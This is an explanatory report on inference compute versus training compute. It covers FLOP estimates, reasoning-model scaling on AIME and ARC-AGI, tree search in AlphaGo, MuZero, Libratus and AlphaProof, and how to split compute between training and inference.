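# Inference compute: what it means for the pace and cost of AI progress

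## Training compute, inference compute and how each is paid for

Inference compute is the computation spent running a trained AI model on a task. Training compute is the computation spent producing that model. The unit for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. More of either can make an AI system perform better, but their costs come at different times and grow for different reasons.

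Language models improved mainly through larger training runs until OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had trained o1 to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model. Its accuracy rose with the amount of training, and it also rose with the computation spent on each question. Researchers call the deliberate use of this second effect inference scaling. (Inference compute also goes by the names test-time compute and run-time compute.)

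A trained language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which the procedure is mostly matrix multiplication. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. One run of the procedure, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 passes, all with the same parameters.

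Training sets a model's parameters. They start at random values, and the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text. At each step, a forward pass predicts the next tokens, a backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. When the developer stops, the trained parameters are a file that anyone who has it can copy and run as often as they like.

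The developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but every use needs its own forward passes, so the inference bill grows with traffic. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes that a better training run improves every future query, while extra inference compute improves only the current one. An advantage of inference compute is that an operator can vary it by query, giving easy questions a quick answer and hard or valuable ones a long deliberation.

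### Two rules of thumb

The standard estimates of both costs go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data. Then

- generating one token takes about 2N FLOP;
- training takes about 6ND FLOP.

The 2 comes from the matrix multiplications. For each token, every parameter requires one multiplication by an incoming value and one addition to a running sum. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two sets of derivatives: one for its own parameters, so that training can adjust them, and one for its inputs, so that the error signal can travel back to the previous layer. Each set takes another 2N, which brings the total for both passes to 6N per training token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*,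 from the Google DeepMind guide How To Scale Your Model, derives this line by line. The same derivation appears in *CWM* (2025), the technical paper for a code-writing model, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factors 2 and 6.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, a person who read a book every day for 70 years would get through about 25,000 books of roughly 100,000 tokens each. The model's training data is about 6,000 times as much text.

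| | FLOP | Number that equals the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 45 billion |
| Answer of 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 450 million |

Even a long answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the training run, but a popular service can give hundreds of millions of answers, so the total can be large. The model's size doesn't affect how many tokens it takes for inference compute to match training compute, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D. Inference compute therefore overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which here means 45 trillion. That figure includes the tokens in users' prompts, since the model has to process them too.

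In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) found that inference over a model's lifetime often uses far more compute than training. They also found that the compute for a single inference tends to be near the square root of the training compute, though it varies widely. Something like this should follow from the rules when developers increase data in step with model size. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, takes a hundred times as much compute to train and ten times as much per token to run.

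Both rules leave out some computation, including attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each new token with the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so 2N is an underestimate for long chains of reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models mostly handled 1,024 tokens at a time. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the text reaches about 64,000 tokens in a large model, or about half that length in a smaller one. If every layer attends to the whole text, the guide's formula nearly doubles the computation for the 100,000-token answer in the example, so about 250 million such answers would match the training run, rather than 450 million.

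Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because they send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N should count only the parameters that a token activates. Such a model can be far larger on disk than a dense model that uses the same compute per token.

Two workloads that use equal FLOP can also cost different amounts. When a chip generates text token by token, its arithmetic units can sit idle while it waits for data from memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that arithmetic is never the bottleneck for attention during generation. Prices depend on this and many other factors, but the FLOP count is the right place to start because it shows what computation must be paid for again with each answer.

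### Ways to spend more on a question

For a model that simply writes answers, the number of floating-point operations per question is roughly 2N × tokens per attempt × number of attempts, where N is the model's parameter count. An operator can raise each of these factors.

A larger model raises N, and is the only option here that makes training more expensive as well as inference. A longer chain of steps raises the number of tokens, because the model works through intermediate results, checks them and sometimes starts again before it answers. With more attempts, the operator runs the same model on the same question many times and chooses among the results by majority vote or with a verifier, which is anything that can check whether an attempt is correct. In a search over alternatives, the system generates partial solutions, evaluates them, drops the weak ones and extends the rest, as game-playing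 programs did long before language models. The compute used for these evaluations should also be included in the total.

These methods don't automatically improve accuracy. Zhao points out that a hundred attempts that share one mistake are no more useful than a single attempt, and that a correct answer among many attempts helps only if the system can recognise it. How much training compute these methods can replace varies with the task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the largest reductions where checking an answer takes little compute, but they expected inference compute to rise by an even larger factor in exchange.

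OpenAI's own figures for o1 illustrate the returns. They come from the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Going from 74% to 83% took 64 times the compute, and going from 83% to 93% multiplied it by about another 16. The last two figures used different selection methods, so they are not points on a single curve, but it is typical for large multiples of compute to produce modest gains.

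### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against training compute and one against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises in close to a straight line. It is easy to miss that the compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. A straight line on such a chart has the form

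score = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

which means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Suppose b is 10. Moving from 40% to 50% then costs ten times as much compute, and moving from 40% to 80% costs 10,000 times as much. Read the other way round, compute has to grow exponentially for the score to grow steadily.

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). Charts of Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line shows exponential growth in the output. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that steady gains require exponential growth in compute. Ord also noted that the o1 charts have no numbers on their compute axes, so an outsider cannot work out how much each gain cost. The two panels may not be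 comparable, either. A commenter under the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* argued that their scales probably differ enormously, since a company can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but nobody could spend that much on a single answer.

One expects brute force to make costs rise exponentially. To see whether o1 did better, Ord compared it with the results in a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. *Large Language Monkeys* ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best result. Its curves also looked nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%, where most of the gains lay. Over a wide enough range, such a curve bends into an S because scores stop at 100%. Ord guessed that o1 was more efficient than blind repetition, but the published charts gave little evidence either way.

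Good evidence of progress would be a change in the curve of score against inference compute, plotted with compute on a log scale. Shifting the whole curve left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which Ord thought useful but unremarkable when compute requirements grow exponentially. A steeper curve is better. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. This halves the exponent in the compute required and so doubles the slope. A curve that levels off at a higher score may be better still. Showing any of these improvements requires testing two systems over overlapping ranges of compute.

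The results for o3, the successor to o1, lacked that overlap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported tests of a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. The preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the compute. That is a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase in compute. At the prices ARC Prize later adopted, one puzzle cost $26 in the first setting and $4,560 in the second, compared with about $5 for a person. Earlier o1 results were far lower, but they also used far less compute. By Ord's reading, the expensive o3 setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting. OpenAI had also trained the preview on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set. Nobody outside the company could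 tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a larger inference budget.

Ord reasoned that if the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, as estimates from Epoch AI suggested, a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% on this benchmark at human cost in less than six years. They did so by the summer of 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* listed Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 91.5% for $0.91 a puzzle. The cost fell much faster than the historical rate, although one benchmark that developers know well is weak evidence for a general rate.

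Ord's way of reading the charts has held up better than his arithmetic. At successively higher effort settings, Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% for $0.67, 91.5% for $0.91, 92.0% for $1.04 and 92.5% for $2.33, so the last half point more than doubled the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* now connects each model's results at different effort levels with a line, which permits the comparison Ord asked for. According to its notes, these lines typically flatten as reasoning time grows. More spending had almost stopped improving Opus 4.8's score, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) recorded 97.5% for the next model at both effort levels tested.

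A developer pays for a better training run once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose the example model gives a billion answers a day. At 1,000 tokens each, by the simple 2N rule, it uses as much compute every 45 days as its training run did. If good results come to require 100,000 tokens each, it uses more than two training runs' worth every day. The developer can spread the cost of a better training run over all those answers, so the training cost per answer falls as use grows. If progress comes from inference instead, its cost recurs with every use, which limits how much progress people can afford.

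## Tree search in AlphaGo, MuZero and later planning systems

Game-playing programs use most of their inference compute to look ahead. A chess or Go program considers its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. These lines of play form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go, so no program can explore the whole tree.

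A program can cut the tree's depth by stopping early and estimating who is ahead, and its breadth by ignoring moves that look bad. The strongest chess programs did both with rules that human experts wrote and tuned, but Go programmers never found rules that were good enough. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves. The networks guided Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses a move by exploring selected lines of play and averaging their results.

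### One move of AlphaGo Zero

The search is easiest to follow in AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and stronger successor from 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two outputs. The policy is a probability for each of 362 possible moves (the board's 361 points, plus passing). The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player about to move, where 1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss.

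The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior, which is the probability that the network's policy gives the move;
- N(s, a), the visit count, which is the number of simulations that have taken the move;
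- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions those simulations reached.

Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection: from the root, the program takes the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and carries on down to a position at the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position's legal moves to the tree, with N and Q at zero.
3. Evaluation: one forward pass of the network gives the priors for those moves and a value for the position.
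4. Backup: the program goes back up the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average. A position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips from one level to the next.

The score in the selection step comes from a formula known as PUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum over all legal moves b is the total number of visits to moves from position s. The constant c, which the developers tune, sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior, shrinks as a move collects visits, and grows slowly while other moves are visited. Early in a search, the priors largely determine where the simulations go. As visits accumulate, the averages become the main influence.

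Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1. After four simulations, A has three visits and an average value of 0.10, B has one visit and an average of 0.20, and C has none. The next three simulations could go as follows, with each score written as average plus bonus.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value found |
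|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | B | 0.50 |
| Sixth | 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44 | 0.35 + 0.22 = 0.57 | 0 + 0.22 = 0.22 | B | −0.55 |
| Seventh | 0.10 + 0.37 = 0.47 | 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 | A | 0.14 |

In the fifth simulation, B's bonus is 0.3 × √4 / (1 + 1) = 0.30, which puts B ahead even though the network's policy gave A a higher prior. The evaluation is good, so B's average rises to 0.35. The sixth simulation follows B again, but this time it reaches a strong reply from the opponent. B's average falls to 0.05, and the seventh simulation returns to A. The visit counts are now four for A, three for B and zero for C. If A's average stayed at 0.11, the twelfth simulation would be the first to try C. A low prior therefore delays a move, and a short search may never try it.

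When the simulations end, the program picks a move with probability proportional to its visit count N raised to the power 1/τ. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 1, the example program would play A four times in seven. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the most visited move, which is the setting for serious games. Visit counts are safer than averages because one lucky evaluation can give a barely explored move the highest average. The program keeps the part of the tree below the move it plays and reuses it in the next search.

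During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation needs one forward pass, so a searched move takes about 1,600 times as much compute as a move straight from the policy. The smaller of the two AlphaGo Zero networks has 38 main layers, each applying about 590,000 parameters at all 361 points of the board. That comes to roughly 16 billion FLOP per evaluation and 26 trillion per move. A language model with 100 billion parameters uses about eight times as much for a 1,000-token answer.

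### From human games to self-play

For the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a training program adjusts a system according to a reward for the results of its actions. The copy played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded for winning. They also trained a separate value network to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

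AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of each simulation with both the value network and a rollout, in which a small, fast policy played the game out and the program recorded who won. The fast policy matched human moves only 24% of the time but needed 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. Weighting the two evaluations equally worked best, winning at least 95% of games against variants that used other combinations of components.

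The value network was an early case of training compute substituting for inference compute. Silver and colleagues could also have evaluated a position by playing it out many times with their strong RL policy. A single pass of the value network came close to the accuracy of that method with 15,000 times less computation. They had to generate and learn from 30 million games of self-play only once, during training, and this reduced the computation needed for every later search.

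A stronger network didn't always make the search stronger. The policy trained with RL won more than 80% of games against the policy trained on human games when neither used search, but the policy trained on human games worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates probability on a single best move.

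AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts. It started from random play, and its one network learned to predict the search's choice of move and the winner of each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Some of the gain came from better network design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

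Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed the remaining features specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using the same training procedure with almost the same settings. DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, and Aske Plaat points out in his textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

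### Strength with and without search

On the Elo scale, a player rated A beats a player rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The AlphaGo Zero paper compares versions of the program in one tournament, in which each version that used search had five seconds per move. GPUs are graphics chips widely used for neural networks, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

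| Program | Source of its training games | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | Self-play only | One forward pass per move | 3,055 |

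Search added 2,130 points to the same trained network. Taken literally, the formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. That rate is too low to check by playing, and ratings this far apart depend on results against a chain of intermediate opponents. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human players in the calculation because ratings from self-play alone come out unrealistically high. Even so, the gain from search is larger than the gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero.

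The bottom row also shows that better training could replace a lot of search. With one evaluation per move, AlphaGo Zero's network was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds per move on 176 GPUs. At that gap, the weaker player wins about three games in eight. The 2016 paper reported a similar result at a lower level of play. Without any search, AlphaGo's RL policy won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Later experiments on the board game Hex measured this trade-off between training and search systematically.

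More hardware at play time brought smaller gains. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and across many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The larger system, with 22 times as many GPUs, won 77% of the games between them, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points.

Conventional chess programs relied far more than AlphaZero on examining large numbers of positions. In the 2017 paper, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program. At one minute per move, that is about 5 million positions per move against 4 billion. In shogi, AlphaZero searched 40,000 positions per second and Elmo, the reigning computer champion, searched 35 million. AlphaZero still won the chess match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi match with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

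AlphaZero still used more computation than Stockfish, because evaluating a position with a neural network takes far more arithmetic than a formula that adds up pieces and patterns. If AlphaZero's network had the layer sizes of AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, one chess evaluation would take about 3 billion FLOP, and AlphaZero would have performed about 240 trillion FLOP per second on its four TPUs. The 64 processor threads that ran Stockfish could do only a small fraction of that. AlphaZero used more arithmetic on each position and chose its positions better, but this approach succeeded only because it had chips built for neural networks.

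The chess match also had unusual conditions. Stockfish had 1 gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions and a fixed minute for each move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. Silver and colleagues provided stronger evidence on inference compute in a test that varied the time per move. AlphaZero's rating rose more with extra time than Stockfish's or Elmo's, contrary to a common view that the older search method was inherently better suited to chess.

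### Search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search depends on exact rules. The program uses them to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Most real problems come with no such simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which learns its own model of the game and searches inside that. It has three parts:

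- a representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state;
- a dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

The four steps of a simulation are nearly the same in MuZero as in AlphaZero, but MuZero uses the dynamics function instead of the game's rules to move down the tree. It excludes illegal moves only at the root, where the real game supplies the list of legal ones. Deeper in the tree it relies on the policy, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games.

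Training adjusts all three functions so that, over five simulated steps, they predict the rewards, the values and the moves that search would choose. It does not require the hidden state to resemble a board or a screen, so the model can leave out anything irrelevant to these predictions, such as the scenery in a video game. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating with a smaller network. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's and a little above the best earlier system's.

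Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested how extra search at play time affected MuZero's strength in Go. They gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as its training searches, which had taken about 0.1 seconds, or 800 simulations. MuZero kept getting stronger over that whole range, and its strength stayed close to that of AlphaZero, which had the exact rules.

The result was different in Atari games, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off, and fell a little in much longer searches. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's first choice.

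Schrittwieser and colleagues' main explanation is the accuracy of the model. Go has simple rules and a fully visible board, so a learned model can come close to the real game. An Atari model has to predict the consequences of actions from images. Each imagined step starts from the previous one, so errors build up with depth. A longer search then uses its extra simulations on situations that might never occur in the real game, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the error.

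These results also suggest that by the end of training, the policy had learned most of what search could add. Search has less to add in Atari games than in Go. Atari games have at most 18 actions, compared with hundreds of legal moves in Go, and good play depends more on reactions than on long plans. MuZero chooses an action about 15 times a second, so the five steps it trained on cover only a third of a second of play. In Go, a player may need to look many moves ahead to see whether a group of stones survives. Tests throughout training showed a much larger gain from longer searches in Go than in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, and in Go the gain did not shrink as the network improved.

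### Poker and hidden information

All these programs are built on the assumption that a position has a value the program can estimate from the board, as in Go or chess. Poker breaks this assumption because the value of a situation depends on cards that the player can't see, and the opponent's bets are evidence about those cards. How good a bet is also depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands. Someone who bets only with strong cards reveals that they are strong, so a good player mixes actions in the right proportions. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information like this.

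Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used a different kind of search in their program Libratus, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Before play began, Libratus computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of two-player poker by playing against itself. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in past play. During a hand, the program calculated a much finer strategy for the rest of the game, taking into account every hand either player might hold. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands.

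Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), extended this to six players. Solving the rest of the hand exactly was no longer practical, so Pluribus looked only a limited distance ahead. Where the lookahead stopped, it let each player choose among four ways of continuing instead of giving the position one fixed value, so it didn't rely on a single guess about its opponents. Computing its starting strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus beat professional players using two ordinary processors and no GPUs during play.

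Brown, who later joined OpenAI, has used this work to argue for inference compute in general. In a 2024 TED AI talk he said that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That model was mostly a large table of precomputed decisions, which treats similar situations as identical. Enlarging such a table adds useful detail slowly, because most of the new entries cover hands that never come up, whereas search adds detail only where the current hand needs it. A neural network generalises between situations much better than a table does, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much search would save elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero's result points in the same direction, and both results come from games with exact rules and a clear score.

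### Good play from fewer simulations

A search that needs hundreds of network evaluations is too slow for many uses, so researchers looked for ways to get the benefit from fewer. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero learned to play effectively with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, though networks trained with more simulations improved faster and scored higher.

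At such small budgets, the visit counts from PUCT search may be a worse guide than the policy was before the search. A program with 100 legal moves and 10 simulations, for example, can't try most of the moves. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues addressed this with Gumbel MuZero, described in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022). The program draws a small set of candidate moves at random according to the policy, without repeats. It divides the simulations equally among them, drops the weaker half, and repeats the process with those that remain. The final choice combines the policy with the values that the search found. If those values are accurate, the procedure can't make the policy worse on average, even with two simulations. Gumbel MuZero matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and did much better than MuZero when simulations were scarce.

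EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), kept MuZero's search but needed less play for training. Among other changes, it added a training signal that pushed each predicted hidden state towards the state computed from the real next screen, which made the learned model more accurate. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it scored nearly twice as high as a human tester on average. The two programs improved search without enlarging it, one by allocating simulations better and EfficientZero by learning a better model.

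### Searching for proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that applies this kind of search to mathematics instead of games. AlphaProof is built around Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A position is the current state of a proof, meaning what is known so far and what remains to be shown. A move is a tactic, a short piece of code that carries out one step of the argument. Like the rules in Go, Lean determines whether a move is allowed and what position results, either rejecting the tactic or returning the new state.

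AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to propose tactics and estimate how many more steps the proof will take. The tree search used for Go needed two changes to work on proofs. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, but a tactic can be any text, so AlphaProof samples a limited number of tactics from the network and draws more along the most important lines. A proof can also split into several parts that all need proving, so the tree has some nodes where one successful branch is enough and others where every branch must succeed. AlphaProof values a split proof by its hardest remaining part.

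Mathematics has no single starting position, so self-play could not supply the training problems. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still train on them by trying to prove or disprove them. The main round of RL used about 80,000 TPU-days.

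This training made search more productive, as it had in Go. The final system solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

Increasing inference compute from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, a 360-fold increase, then added over 10 percentage points on both the Olympiad problems and problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. On average, each tenfold increase in search added about four points.

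For problems that this search could not solve, AlphaProof used test-time RL. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases or generalisations, and trained on them with the same method as in the main run, so that the network's parameters adapted to that problem. This added 15 points to the 12-hour search's score on each set of problems. Many of the new solutions came within the first 50 TPU-days, which is already 100 times the search budget, and others took longer.

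Test-time RL changes the model's parameters, as training does, but its compute use grows with the number of problems, like that of inference, because the developer has to run it again for each one. At 200 TPU-days per problem, 400 problems would take as much compute as the main round of RL. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry after several days of computation, whereas human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached the score of a silver medallist.

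### When search pays

Search depends on knowing what each move leads to. Go and Lean provide this exactly, but MuZero's results on Atari suggest that relying on a learned model limits how much search is worth doing. MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, so handling dice or other random events would need a different design. Even an accurate model helps little if training provides no rewards from which to learn value estimates. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores nothing until they complete a long series of correct actions. MuZero's training gave it no reward to guide the search, and it scored zero, compared with 4,753 for a human tester.

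A search also needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A finished game of Go has a winner, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. According to Hubert and colleagues, reliably checking mathematical reasoning in ordinary language is still an open problem. Even for AlphaProof, experts had to write the benchmark problems in Lean by hand, and the team left out Olympiad geometry because Lean's mathematical library did not cover it well enough.

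The number of possible moves matters because every simulation of a poor move is wasted. A good policy made 250 legal moves manageable in Go. Sampling did the same for tactics in Lean, where each step is short and Lean rejects invalid ones immediately. Ordinary writing is harder to divide into steps. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, and a single choice, such as how to structure an argument, may take hundreds of tokens to carry out. For tasks such as drafting a contract or advising a patient, the model also has no simulator to show what would happen next and no final score to send back up the tree.

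## How training compute and inference compute substitute for each other

AlphaGo Zero's results show that more training can replace some search, but a developer planning a budget needs to know how much search a given amount of training replaces. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the amount of compute.

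### An exchange rate from Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved about 2,800 copies over the course of training and rated them by having them play each other. He set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero, using as his reference MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Because such small networks run quickly, the project took only about 600 hours of GPU time.

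On every board, the best rating stayed flat at first as training compute grew, then climbed, then levelled off at perfect play. In the rising range, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points, so doubling compute added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones pointed out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

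In those matches, the programs searched a tree of 64 nodes (positions) for each move, as they had in training. Jones then took some of the 9×9 models and varied the tree from 1 node (no search) to 512. Each model's rating rose along an S-shaped curve as the tree grew. From these curves he worked out which combinations of training and inference compute reached a given rating. Ten times as much training compute cut the inference compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15, until the tree was down to a single node.

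Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute substituted for each other so evenly, because he had expected an improvement in play to take much less inference compute than training compute. He explains that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all the positions the program might meet. The absolute amounts are very different. One of the networks that could play 9×9 perfectly used about 32 million FLOP for a 64-node search. Jones's upper limit for a 9×9 training run was 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough for about 3 billion of those searches. Whether it is worth training ten times longer to search 15 times less depends on how many moves the program will play.

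### What the rate implies for a budget

Let C be the training compute, c the inference compute for each use, and n the number of uses. The logarithm of 15 is about 1.18, so Jones's rate means that, at a fixed level of performance,

c = a × C^(−1.18),

where a is a constant that depends on the level of performance. The total compute is then

C + nc = C + n × a × C^(−1.18).

More training raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where a little extra training costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where the derivative with respect to C is zero:

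1 − 1.18 × n × a × C^(−2.18) = 0.

Multiplying by C gives C = 1.18 × nc, so nc is about 0.85 × C. The developer should therefore devote about 54% of total compute to training and 46% to inference, however many uses there are. With 100 times as many uses, though, the best training run is about 8 times larger, and each use takes about one-twelfth as much compute.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reached nearly the same answer with a more general method. It assumed for simplicity that a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a tenfold cut in inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could then get the same performance with 10 units on each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. Under this assumption, an equal split always uses the least total compute. More generally, if β orders of magnitude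 (factors of ten) of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the best share for training is α / (α + β). Jones's rate, with α = 1.18 and β = 1, gives the same 54%. One side of the best split would be ten or more times the other only if α and β differed by at least a factor of ten.

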